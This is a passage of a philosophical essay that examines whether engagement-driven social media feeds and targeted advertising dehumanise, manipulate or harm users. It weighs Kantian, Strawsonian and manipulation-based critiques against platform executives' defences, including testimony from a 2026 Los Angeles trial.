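- **Tracking her on a shop's website** passes only if she knows about the pixel and has some way to stop it.
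- **Showing a new parent the expensive thermometers first**, as in the Federal Trade Commission's hypothetical example, fails. The parent doesn't know that the shop has guessed anything, and might well scroll down if they did.

But failing the test can't be enough to make an act wrong. A collapsed jogger has no chance to refuse when a passer-by starts resuscitation, and someone who plans a surprise party may have to lie to a sister-in-law who can't keep secrets. These cases seem innocent because the jogger and the sister-in-law would share the goal. The new parent, by contrast, has no reason to share the shop's goal of selling a more expensive thermometer.

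On one reading of Kant, a person cannot share someone else's goal if pursuing it would defeat a goal of her own that she isn't willing to give up. If the woman wants to be asleep by eleven, she can't consistently also want autoplay to keep her watching until midnight. If she is stuck at a bus stop in the afternoon with nothing to do, there is no conflict. The company could therefore be using her merely as a means through autoplay in the evening but not in the afternoon, and it couldn't tell the difference from her watch time.

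Two tennis players who both want to be champion can't share each other's goals, but neither wrongs the other by playing to win, because both freely entered the contest. A defender of the platforms might say that buyers and sellers are in a similar position, since each wants the better deal. But people who open an app to see what their sister has sent don't usually think of themselves as competing with the platform over how they spend their evening.

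Kleingeld's account is stricter than O'Neill's. It requires that one make the use conditional on the other person's actual consent, and do so as a matter of moral principle. A company that asks permission only where a regulator insists would fail this test, even where users say yes. The encyclopedia's objection is that the account counts far too many acts as using someone merely as a means, including moving so that a stranger's head keeps the sun out of one's eyes. Using someone may also be wrong even when that person consents. A rich man could offer to pay for a poor mother's children to go to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave, and many people would say he wrongs her even if she accepts with full knowledge of the terms.

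Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*, apply Kant's rule against treating people as mere means to companies that maximise engagement. They argue that these companies break the rule by pursuing profit with little or no regard for people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals. They would say the same of a company that tried this and failed. To show that a wrong need not make anyone worse off, they describe an airline that refuses to sell a Black man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The airline still wronged him, even though its refusal saved his life.

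The airline example is a convincing case of wronging people without harming them, but it doesn't establish that maximising engagement also does this. The airline's policy makes its disrespect plain, whereas Aylsworth and Castro have to show that technology companies disregard what their users are trying to do. Much of their evidence is that companies exploit weaknesses such as the fear of missing out, and people who object to manipulation cite the same evidence.

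### The lover and the pillow

One of Nussbaum's own examples is awkward for critics. If she lies in bed with her head on her lover's stomach, she is using him as a pillow. This is fine if he consents or wouldn't mind, it doesn't hurt him, and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Perhaps the woman on the bus is glad of the dog videos and doesn't mind being a source of advertising revenue.

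It is harder to say what "more than a pillow" would mean for a company. Nussbaum imagines a man telling a woman who is about to travel to an important interview that she could just send some pictures instead. This is almost certainly offensive from an acquaintance, but it may be a welcome joke from a close friend whose respect she is sure of. Meta has no such friendship with the woman. Nearly all its dealings with her take place through its apps, so any wider regard for her has to show in how it runs them. That could be enough, since a bus company shows sufficient regard for passengers who are strangers to it by getting them there safely and not cheating them.

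In a footnote, Nussbaum suggests asking how far lying on her lover stops him from doing things that matter to him, such as eating, sleeping or reading a book. Aylsworth and Castro quote a woman named Esther who buys books, opens them, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. By Nussbaum's test, Esther has a complaint, but someone who looks at Instagram for ten minutes a day probably doesn't. Esther's complaint is at least partly about harm, though, so critics who rely on cases like hers partly give up the claim that the treatment is wrong regardless of its consequences.

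### People as something to be managed

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* contrasts two attitudes towards people. People normally deal with each other as participants in a relationship, and they care a great deal whether others mean them well. If someone treads on a man's hand, it hurts as much by accident as out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt far more. In the *objective attitude*, one instead sees a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". One can pity, negotiate with or even love people while seeing them this way, but one can't reason with them or really quarrel with them.

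A product team deciding how many notifications to send does something very similar. It runs an A/B test instead of trying to persuade the woman that the app is worth opening. She can't argue back, either, since pressing "not interested" lowers a prediction without anyone hearing an objection.

Strawson thought that the objective attitude was not always wrong, and that people could take it towards ordinary adults as well as small children and the mentally ill. They might do so out of curiosity, to escape the strain of involvement, or "as an aid to policy". Traffic engineers take it whenever they time a set of lights, and drivers don't feel demeaned. But Strawson also thought that human beings can't normally keep it up for long. A teacher who tries to manage a class this way will sooner or later get into an argument with someone. The people who tune a feed for billions of users can keep it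 up indefinitely, because they hardly ever meet those users at work.

Distance makes the objective attitude easier to sustain, but traffic engineers rarely meet drivers either. If there is a moral difference, it is presumably that traffic lights help drivers get where they were already going. Whether the objective attitude wrongs anyone seems to depend again on shared goals.

### Whether software can demean anyone

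A recommender system multiplies lists of numbers and has no attitude towards the woman, objective or otherwise. An obvious objection is that it therefore can't demean her, any more than a thermostat can.

How much this objection proves depends on what one means by dehumanisation. In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, Fritts and Cabrera list eight meanings of the word that the philosopher D. L. Smith collected from other scholars. Some describe mental states, such as thinking of others as subhuman, which a ranking model cannot have. Others describe treatment, such as using people merely as means, or treating them in a way that erodes some of their distinctively human attributes. A company could do either of these by running software, without anyone there thinking ill of its users.

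Fritts and Cabrera also warn against confusing the complaint that people are treated as less than human with the complaint that humans are taken out of a process. In a survey of 484 human resources professionals, the most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms was that they would dehumanise recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera think the respondents meant that the algorithms would take humans out of the process. That isn't wrong by definition, since no one objects to a robot doing the vacuuming. To show that it is wrong in hiring, Fritts and Cabrera need a further argument, that the values built into an algorithm differ from those of a human recruiter. Critics of feeds need a similar argument, because a feed doesn't insult users merely by selecting videos without a human editor. They have to say how the values built into the system differ from an editor's.

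Writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, van der Gun and Guest (2024) describe what they call non-intentional dehumanisation, a side effect that can occur even when a system works perfectly and the people behind it have good aims. In their account, designers have to reduce the world to parts that they can measure and compare before they can optimise anything. The system then maximises one part and disregards the others. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology leads people to see the world, and one another, as a stock of resources.

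Their best example is the electronic health record, which can improve diagnosis by comparing a patient with many similar patients. Unlike a stethoscope, it doesn't require the doctor to come close and examine the patient's body. More patients may get better while each gets less of the doctor's attention, even though nobody wishes them harm.

On this account, the attitude belongs to the people who see others through the technology. A manager who spends all day seeing users as a line on a retention chart may come to think of them that way, with the indifference that Haslam associates with mechanistic dehumanisation. This seems plausible, but van der Gun and Guest argue from examples and do not measure anyone's attitudes. Another manager might look at the same chart and worry about what it leaves out.

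Nussbaum offers a way to judge how people are treated without knowing what anybody feels. When she criticises a pornographic novel, she looks at the view of women that the text as a whole conveys, and makes no claim about the real author's motives. One could similarly judge a feed by what its design rewards. The weights in X's ranking formula would then be evidence of how X treats its users, whatever its engineers think of them. The comparison is imperfect because Nussbaum is partly worried about what readers learn from the novel, and few X users have read the formula.

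### Audiences, raw material and cogs

Economic critics begin with what the company sells. The media scholar Dallas Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, argued that advertisers buy audiences "with predictable specifications", such as age, income and car ownership. Broadcasters produce these audiences, and research firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that advertisers receive what they paid for. He called the programmes a "free lunch", like the snacks that saloons once put out to attract drinkers. Smythe thought that talk of manipulation missed the point. He saw watching as a form of work, because viewers do the advertiser's marketing by learning which brands to buy. He also calculated that Canadian audiences in 1975 paid about three times as much towards the cost of broadcasting as the broadcasters and cable companies did.

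Feeds fit this description better than television did. Platforms can offer advertisers a prediction about each person, while broadcasters had only broad categories. Tracking pixels measure the audience, as Nielsen did for television, by reporting who went on to buy. *Toward a Political Economy of ‘Audience Labour’* applies Smythe's idea to digital media users and argues that advertisers buy the audience's capacity to pay attention.

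The claim that people are the product is still too strong. In *Probing the Blindspot*, a reply to Smythe, Sut Jhally (1982) argued that the idea of the audience as a commodity could be defended only by developing the theory further. A landlord who rents out a billboard beside a busy road sells access to passing drivers' attention, but it would be odd to say that the landlord has sold the drivers. Smythe's account does explain why a company might look after its audience and still think of it as inventory.

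Shoshana Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, is more concerned with behaviour than with attention. Her term *surveillance capitalism* refers to an economic order that "claims human experience as free raw material" for hidden commercial practices. In a passage quoted in *The goal is to automate us* (2019), she explains that companies turn people's experience into data and use some of it to improve the service. They treat the rest as a "behavioural surplus" that belongs to them, use machine learning to turn it into predictions of what people will do, and trade the predictions in a new kind of market.

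The auction for the space on the woman's screen is a small example. She looked at running shoes for her own reasons, and the platform gained the extra cent. Zuboff's terms don't fit exactly, because the shop buys the space on her screen rather than the prediction about her, though the price depends on that prediction. Zuboff also makes much larger claims, including that surveillance capitalism threatens human nature as seriously as industrial capitalism threatened the natural world. An advertising auction can't support those claims by itself, because a company could profit from predicting people without changing them.

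In *How Personalization Leads to Homogeneity*, Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Deven Desai worry about what personalisation turns people into. They argue that companies personalise what they show people in order to standardise how people respond. A charity that wants $100 from each of a thousand people might send each of them a different message and get the same donation from all of them. In a feed, one person stops for a dog and another for an argument about nurses' pay, but both scroll, like, share and see adverts. Frischmann and Desai say that technology companies hold and spread a view of people as "programmable cogs". They accept that users get something they want from personalisation, since otherwise it wouldn't work.

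Machidon (2025) states a similar worry in mathematical terms in *Beyond Algorethics*, arguing that recommender systems reduce the user to an input-output function in which behavioural data *x* yields a recommendation *y*. Strictly, that function describes the recommender, but the ranking model contains something closer to what he has in mind. Given any post, it estimates the chance that this woman will reply, so it represents her as something that takes in posts and produces actions. Such a model need not be demeaning. A cardiologist's model of a patient also leaves out nearly everything about the patient, and patients generally want their cardiologist to have one.

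Getting the same response from everyone isn't sinister in itself either. A public library offers different books to different people, and they all respond by borrowing books. Frischmann and Desai's worry would be much more serious if months of personalised posts made people more predictable, or changed what they believed and wanted. They say repeated engagement can have these effects but doesn't have to.

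## The view that the wrong is manipulation or harm, not dehumanisation

Many critics of feeds and targeted adverts criticise influence that people can't see, or harms such as lost sleep, without accusing anyone of treating people as objects. Their criticism would be just as strong if everyone at the companies deeply respected their users. Some also think "dehumanisation" describes these practices badly, because the techniques only work on human beings.

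### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the most developed account of the manipulation view in *Online Manipulation*. They start with a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that customers stay out later in summer, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the team can weigh the argument or the offer and say no. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option, but they still understand their situation and decide for themselves. If she makes the same threat but has no power to sack anyone, she manipulates them, because she interferes with their decision in a way they can't see.

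Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making. On this definition, manipulation need not lead to a bad decision. Suppose someone loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of him, they are tempting him openly, so they don't manipulate him even if he gives in. Now suppose he plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. If other friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink as a result, they have manipulated him, even though his decision was better by his own standards.

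It is often impossible to prove that a hidden influence changed what somebody did, so Susser and colleagues concentrate on *manipulative practices*, which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. These practices must be hidden. They usually work by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, and targeting particular people makes this more effective.

In May 2017, *The Australian* described a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". A girl who saw an advert for a diet plan at such a moment would be unlikely to know why it had appeared then. Such an advert would have all three features. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that this would be manipulative, and say the only question is whether Facebook did it. The company denied offering tools to target adverts in this way.

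Autoplay is harder to classify as manipulation. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar feature at Uber, which lines up a driver's next passenger before the current ride ends, much as streaming services line up the next episode. This exploits people's need for time to decide whether to stop. But drivers probably understand what is happening, so Susser and colleagues conclude that the feature is not obviously manipulative. By the same reasoning, autoplay doesn't obviously manipulate the woman on the bus, even if it keeps her up late. This is a problem for anyone who hoped the theory would condemn the best-known engagement features.

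Ranking by predicted replies is harder to classify. The woman may assume the columnist's post is at the top of her feed because she might like it, when it is there because she is likely to reply. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it violates assumptions that people can usually rely on. But X has published its ranking weights, which makes it harder to argue that the company intends to hide anything.

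Other philosophers think that people can manipulate each other openly. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that either the colleague can't resist, in which case this is coercion, or he can, in which case he has acted on a bad reason. This reply is hard to accept, since the employee seems to be exploiting the colleague's weakness in the way that makes manipulation objectionable. If Gorin is right, autoplay may be manipulative after all, because knowing how a habit works often doesn't help people break it.

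Some philosophers also doubt that targeted adverts seriously wrong many individuals, because each advert rarely works. They worry more about the combined effect. Suppose a political message changes the vote of one in every 500 people who see it. If a campaign shows it to five million people, it gains 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Hardly any viewers have much to complain about individually, but whoever controls the message has considerable power over the electorate.

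### When nobody intends it

If manipulation has to be intentional, a critic must be able to say who had the intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, finds problems with attributing it to the company, its employees or its algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to be a good guide to what it intends. Each employee may be unable to foresee what their joint work will do. Attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial.

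Graff imagines that Alice scrolls past photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and buys concert tickets through an advert. If her friend Brandon had happened to message her at that moment suggesting the concert, she might have said yes in the same state of mind, but he wouldn't have manipulated her, because he didn't know how she felt. The feed's algorithm has learned that people like Alice buy tickets after seeing such photos, though perhaps nobody at the company knows this either.

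Pepp and colleagues propose one solution, which is to ask why the influence occurs. Brandon would have sent the same message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the feed showed her those posts partly because of their effect on people like her. Graff objects that a neural network's output is often impossible to explain. This objection is weaker for features that a team chose through A/B tests. If a company keeps autoplay because it raised watch time in a test, the test records show why the feature is there, whatever anyone intended.

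Graff prefers to treat the wrong as a form of negligence. A housing company that neglects a building until it collapses on the tenants has wronged them, whatever it intended. Graff argues that online influence is likewise wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could refrain from it. To be autonomous in this sense, people must be able to act for good reasons, and their decisions must fit reasonably well with their longer-term commitments. If Alice has decided to learn French, one evening at a concert hardly matters, but she has less control over her life if her feed regularly determines how she spends her evenings.

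This argument depends on people generally being better able to run their own lives when social media algorithms aren't influencing them. Graff argues that this is plausible because the algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that ordinary encounters don't, but offers examples rather than comprehensive evidence.

### Desires that people don't endorse

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes a related argument about authenticity, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between *first-order desires*, such as wanting a cigarette, and *second-order desires*, such as wanting not to want one. Brown holds that people are true to themselves, in one important sense, when they act on desires they endorse on reflection.

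A recommender system learns mainly from behaviour, which doesn't reveal which desires someone endorses. Brown gives the example of a person who stops scrolling for twelve seconds while a video plays. He may have enjoyed it, thought it was a waste of time, watched it because he hated it, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown concludes that recommenders, by design, pull people's actions away from the desires they endorse.

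The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that the system can't distinguish the desires people endorse from those they don't, but such a system might still satisfy the endorsed desires much of the time. To show that it draws people away from those desires, Brown also needs evidence that things people regret watching hold their attention especially well.

In an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, participants could set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but it doesn't establish how much of the excess is due to the ranking of feeds rather than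 messages from friends or having a phone within reach.

Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills up with conservative religious posts. Farah decides she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives, but she is actually being shown the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their recommendations and give people more control over them.

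Graff points out a difficulty for any theory based on Frankfurt's distinction. A woman raised to put her husband's wishes before her own may endorse this wholeheartedly, and it would be strange to call her autonomous for that reason. If a feed could change what people approve of as well as what they do, their actions would match their second-order desires, and Brown's test would not detect a problem.

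### Harm, whatever anyone's attitude

The simplest alternative view is that the wrong lies in harm. If the woman loses an hour's sleep every night to autoplay, she is worse off whatever its designers' attitude to her. A critic who takes this view doesn't have to prove that the influence was hidden or intended, and can object to autoplay even if Susser and colleagues are right that it isn't manipulative. The critic can also judge how serious each case is, since months of compulsive use are worse than ten wasted minutes.

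A critic who thinks the wrong is harm has to show that the feed caused the injury, which is also hard to prove in court. Someone who scrolls at two in the morning may be awake because of the phone, or may have picked it up because she couldn't sleep.

The harm view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with attempts that fail. If Facebook had aimed an advert at a miserable fourteen-year-old and she had ignored it, she would have suffered no harm, but most people would still object. Graff's emphasis on risk helps explain why. Someone whose landlord knowingly exposes them to asbestos has a complaint even if they never fall ill, and the girl could complain in the same way about a system built to find her when she felt worst. But risk does not account for the disrespect shown by the racist airline in Aylsworth and Castro's example.

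### Exploiting what is human

Some scholars doubt that dehumanisation explains even the cases it seems to fit best. Johannes Lang of the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) studied violence in the Nazi camps. DIIS's *Challenging the concept of dehumanization* explains that psychologists typically assume perpetrators must see their victims as less than human before they can kill them. Lang thinks this misreads much of the face-to-face cruelty, which gave the perpetrators a feeling of power over another human being that they could not have had over a thing.

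The philosopher Kate Manne makes a similar point about misogyny. A man who punishes a woman for withholding admiration or care knows that she is a person, since only a person could give him those things. D. L. Smith defends the concept of dehumanisation but accepts that there is something paradoxical about it. As Fritts and Cabrera describe his account, people who dehumanise others may see them as human and subhuman at the same time. This makes the theory harder to test, because evidence that a perpetrator recognised a victim's humanity no longer counts against it.

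Fritts and Cabrera think it would be offensive to compare hiring software with genocide, and the same is true of feeds. The concept of dehumanisation is also open to doubt in much milder cases. When an app notifies the woman on the bus that a friend has commented on her photo, she opens it because she cares what her friends think. A product team that relies on this must assume that she has feelings and wants approval. Haslam's mechanistic dehumanisation involves denying that people have warmth and feeling, which seems to be the opposite of how the team sees her.

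Critics can reply that exploiting human traits in this way is what they mean by objectification. The philosopher Robert Noggle calls beliefs, desires and emotions "psychological levers" that a manipulator adjusts. Allen Wood, also a philosopher, compares the manipulator to the driver of a car, which moves under its own power but goes where the driver steers it. Drivers have to know something about their cars, and a team could likewise know all about the woman's wish for approval and still treat it as another control.

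This is a good defence of the charge of objectification, which concerns how people are treated. It is a weaker defence of the charge of "dehumanisation" in Haslam's sense, because someone who uses people's feelings to influence them hasn't denied that they have feelings. Critics who mean objectification would do better to say so. Fritts and Cabrera note that people often call new technology "dehumanising" to express little more than general disapproval.

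Disagreement remains about cases in which nobody is manipulated or harmed. If a woman sees a photo of a heron in her feed, is glad she did, scrolls past a clearly labelled advert for binoculars and puts her phone away, only people who think that treating her as an object is wrong in itself still have a complaint.

### What psychologists have measured

Whether people feel like objects is a separate question, and psychologists usually study it by asking them. *Validation of a Perception of Objectification in the Workplace Short Scale (POWS)* compares two questionnaires, one asking employees about objectification at work and the other asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far words such as "tool", "thing" and "machine" apply to them. The scores had a correlation of 0.75, so the questionnaires seem to measure much the same feeling, though the correlation does not show what causes it. The feeling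 is also different from disliking one's job. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* points out that job satisfaction is about whether people like their work, not whether their employer recognises them as people. Similarly, someone could presumably enjoy using a feed and still feel like a tool.

People use the language of dehumanisation when they think about algorithms. In a laboratory study described in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants thought aloud about decisions made by computers, including one that had denied an employee a promotion. Many reacted first to the indignity or "weirdness" of it, and one called the system "rude". However, they were commenting on someone else's case, and people may react differently to their own.

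Experiments that put people under algorithmic supervision have had mixed results:

| Experiment | Participants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* | 107, 157, 117 and 814 in four experiments | People monitored by an algorithm instead of a human generally felt less autonomous and criticised the monitoring more. In two experiments they also performed worse. |
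| Abel, Dawi and colleagues, in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* | 1,491 US volunteers writing fundraising messages | AI evaluation reduced effort by 11–14% among volunteers with low commitment. |
| Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* | 382 people working in the video game Minecraft | An AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, without reducing motivation or the sense of fairness. |

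The Minecraft result is the most surprising. Dong and colleagues link it to a muted emotional response, which fits Strawson's observation that people resent ill will more than injury. A worker may not take a pay cut personally if it comes from software. That suggests people don't always feel demeaned by an algorithm, but a company could use this muted response to pay them less. Autonomy, effort and fairness are also only indirect evidence of whether anyone feels like an object.

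Algorithmic management may also change how people see each other. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants. People managed by algorithms were less motivated to help others, which the researchers attribute to a greater tendency to see others as objects. *Nonhuman treatment reduces helping others* describes a different process, in which people treated as less than human come to see themselves that way and then help less. Granulo (2024) urges companies that use algorithmic management to counteract its effect on helping, which he considers vital to success at work.

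### From the workplace to the feed

None of these experiments involved a social media feed, and their results may not carry over to one. A bad rating can cost a worker money, whereas the woman on the bus loses no pay when X predicts that she will reply to a columnist. She also never sees the prediction, while workers often know that they are being evaluated. The purpose of the monitoring also matters. Schlund and Zitek found that people minded algorithmic surveillance less when told it was there to help them develop, and platforms tend to present personalisation as a service to the user.

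Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human "Resources"?*, note that people use more transactional language at work and are less interested in making close friends there. An algorithm that encourages people to treat each other as tools might therefore have more effect in an office than among friends.

The findings probably apply best to people who post for a living, because their income depends on their view counts, which work much like a performance rating. Researchers could test ordinary users more directly by randomly assigning them either a feed ranked by predicted behaviour or a chronological one, explaining how it works, and asking how far they feel like a "tool" or a "thing". They could also observe how willing each group is to help a stranger.

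Even a clear result would not settle whether feeds manipulate people. Hidden influence works best on people who don't notice it, so a user's feeling of being well treated is no evidence against manipulation.

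## The defence that platforms serve what people choose

Defenders of a platform can fairly ask what would count in its favour if neither a user's contentment nor her decision to come back does. They give more weight to what she does than to what critics think of it.

Facebook's fullest case is Nick Clegg's essay *You and the Algorithm* (2021), written when he was the company's vice-president of global affairs. Meta and YouTube executives made similar arguments under oath in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial where a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said their apps had harmed her as a child. The executives had an interest in persuading the jury, which saw internal documents that seemed to contradict some of the testimony and found against both companies. Their arguments still need an answer, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on the motives of the person making it.

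### People keep coming back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that he believes in the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them (Education Week, 2026). He also asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, said the company had designed the platform "to give people the most value". The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* reports that he counts a lot of scrolling as a failure, because it means that people haven't found what they came to watch.

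Economists use the term *revealed preferences* for the wants that people show through their choices, and there are good reasons to take these wants seriously. The woman on the bus knows that her shift was awful, that she has nine minutes to fill and that dog videos are a running joke with her sister. A critic who calls the videos a waste of time knows none of this, and may be judging them by personal taste. Asking people what they want has its own problems, since someone may claim in a survey to want more documentaries because it sounds better.

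Occasional regret doesn't refute the argument either. The Star's *Instagram CEO denies addiction claims in landmark US trial* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, compared heavy use to staying up very late watching a Netflix series. Many people have regretted doing that, but few conclude that television drama is worthless to them.

But Zuckerberg's assumption that people use valuable things more does not establish what the defence needs, which is that people value the things they use more. They may also use things out of habit or because they are waiting for a reply. Mosseri acknowledged that "problematic use", which he defined as spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about, "definitely happens", according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*. Experiments can help to show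 how common such use is, and how much people would pay to keep or give up these services.

The Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg called time spent on Instagram a "proxy" for whether people find it valuable. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said that time had been a major engagement goal until sometime in 2017, and that Meta had since focused on other measures. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to improve the products for people "in ways that they want". Whether Meta has done so depends on what the newer measures track.

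Mosseri added that decisions which profit Meta but harm people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. That may be true, but a company that relies on short A/B tests can take a long time to detect the damage to its business.

### The shopkeeper and the cook

One defence of recommender systems is that they predict what people will do, as shopkeepers do, but for more people and with better records. A baker who makes fewer loaves on Mondays is predicting demand. When a newsagent sees a regular walk in and reaches for the racing paper, the prediction is about one person, who is probably pleased. In his essay, reprinted in full by SmartCompany, Clegg asks readers to imagine Netflix listing its whole catalogue alphabetically. He also compares ranking to a spam filter.

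His main analogy is a couple making dinner. One partner chooses and buys the ingredients, and the other decides what to cook with them. Facebook users are like the shopper when they choose friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm is like the cook.

The argument works against the claim that prediction is demeaning in itself, but Clegg's dinner analogy supports a narrower conclusion than he wants. The partner who cooks also eats the meal, whereas Meta earns money from the time users spend on its feeds. The partner also cooks with what is in the basket, while a feed includes posts from accounts the user didn't choose, such as a columnist the nurse doesn't follow. Clegg himself notes that the couple both understand what they are putting in and getting out, and that the relationship between a user and an algorithm "isn't as transparent".

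A defender might reply that shopkeepers have their own interests too. They put chocolate by the till because tired people buy it, and hardly anyone calls this a violation of human dignity. But shoppers can see the chocolate, pass it only once and know how much money they spend on it. A feed changes in response to everything a user looks at, and the company can test on millions of people which arrangement keeps them on the platform. So the comparison justifies predicting what people want, but not every use of those predictions.

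The defence also assumes that people's wants exist before the platform predicts them. The baker's forecast for Monday doesn't change how much anyone likes bread. If a feed gradually changes people's tastes, it is doing more than the baker, who only predicts what people will buy.

### A free service that people can leave

Kant's rule allows people to use each other as means, but not merely as means. Defenders say that Meta stays well within it. The company uses the woman's attention to make money, but in return she gets, for free, messages from her sister, dog videos and a way to keep up with friends, and she can delete the app if she thinks this is a bad bargain. Clegg says that personalised advertising lets billions of people use social media for free, is more useful to them than irrelevant adverts and gives small businesses tools that only the largest firms used to have.

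Clegg also gives an example of Facebook accepting losses for its users' sake. In 2018 it changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family over those from pages, and Zuckerberg said in advance that people would spend less time on the site. Clegg reports that time on Facebook fell by 50 million hours a day and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value.

If this account is complete, the change is some evidence of regard for users, though a company can also benefit from people spending less time on its platform now if they stay for more years. Mosseri told the jury he could hardly imagine a case where prioritising safety hurt revenue. If he is right, self-interest alone could explain Meta's safety measures.

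The freedom to leave matters more to the defence, but it is less useful to someone whose friends stay. Zuckerberg said that people who don't feel safe eventually "go and join another community". Although a whole community can move together, the woman can't make hers move with her.

Suppose a group of friends all use Instagram. Each gets 10 points of benefit a week from being on the same app as the others and loses 6 to Instagram's drawbacks, for a net gain of 4. If the whole group moved to an app whose drawbacks took away only 1 point, each would gain 9. But anyone who moved alone would lose the 10 points and end up at −1. So they all stay, and the company can truthfully say that each of them chose to.

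The woman could leave only in part, by keeping the messages and ignoring the feed, or by using more than one app. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) that YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, told jurors that users could disable or modify every feature Kaley's lawyer had criticised.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model of someone who withdraws partly, by clicking on less. In their model, a person who reads a recommended item moves to a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the item's. If she ignores the item, only the first two count. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Say that hers was originally 0, her friends average 0.6 and the item is at 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (all invented):

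- If she reads it: (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.38
- If she ignores it: [(0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.6)] ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.23

Ignoring the item limits how far her opinion moves, but the feed still influences her through friends who keep reading. If the feed and her friends stay far enough from her original opinion, and she clicks less each time her opinion drifts too far from it, she ends up clicking on almost nothing. The model illustrates how friends can limit a person's independence from a feed, but it isn't evidence of how strongly they do so in real life.

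Consent is a further difficulty, because people can't refuse a practice they don't know about. Clegg concedes that people had "limited insight" into how Facebook selected what they saw and how they could change it. He also says that the option to see posts in chronological order hadn't always been easy to find, and announces a menu to make it easier. Most adults probably understand that they get a free service in return for seeing adverts, but they are much less likely to have knowingly agreed to a formula that gives an angry reply ten times the weight of a like.

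### Billions of front pages

Broadcasting arguably treated people as more interchangeable than feeds do, since a television channel sent everyone the same programmes. Clegg contrasts the newspaper editor who chooses one front page for millions of readers with Facebook's "billions of front pages", each for one person. Someone who repairs old clarinets in a small town might never see a television programme about it, but a feed could introduce her to forty other people who do the same.

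Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, think that personalisation can support people's sense of who they are if it matches what they really care about. They add that people often have poor insight into their own motives, so a system's picture of someone's tastes may sometimes be more accurate than her own. Ellie House's experience with Netflix and Spotify is a fairly good example of this.

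The picture can also be wrong. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that recommenders sort people into broad categories that may have little to do with how they see themselves, and that repeatedly seeing the same things can make a category more important to them. Recommenders also tend to promote already popular items at the expense of those that might interest minorities. The clarinet repairer may therefore get less individual attention than the defence suggests.

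Even perfect attention to individuals wouldn't show that a company respects them. A card sharp studies each player much more closely than an honest dealer does. Respect depends on what the company is trying to learn about people, and a ranking formula mainly predicts what each person will do next.

### Whether critics deny people's agency

Clegg complains that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He thinks people can generally be trusted to know what is best for them. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about Instagram's appearance-altering filters. Experts hired by Meta had agreed that the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, but he called removing them "paternalistic". He told the jury that Meta let people use the filters but did not recommend them.

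According to this objection, the critics also take what Strawson called the objective attitude. Someone who says that the woman on the bus can't help herself, and that a regulator should protect her from autoplay, is treating her as something to be managed. She also votes, signs contracts and looks after patients, and nobody suggests that she is too easily influenced to do these things.

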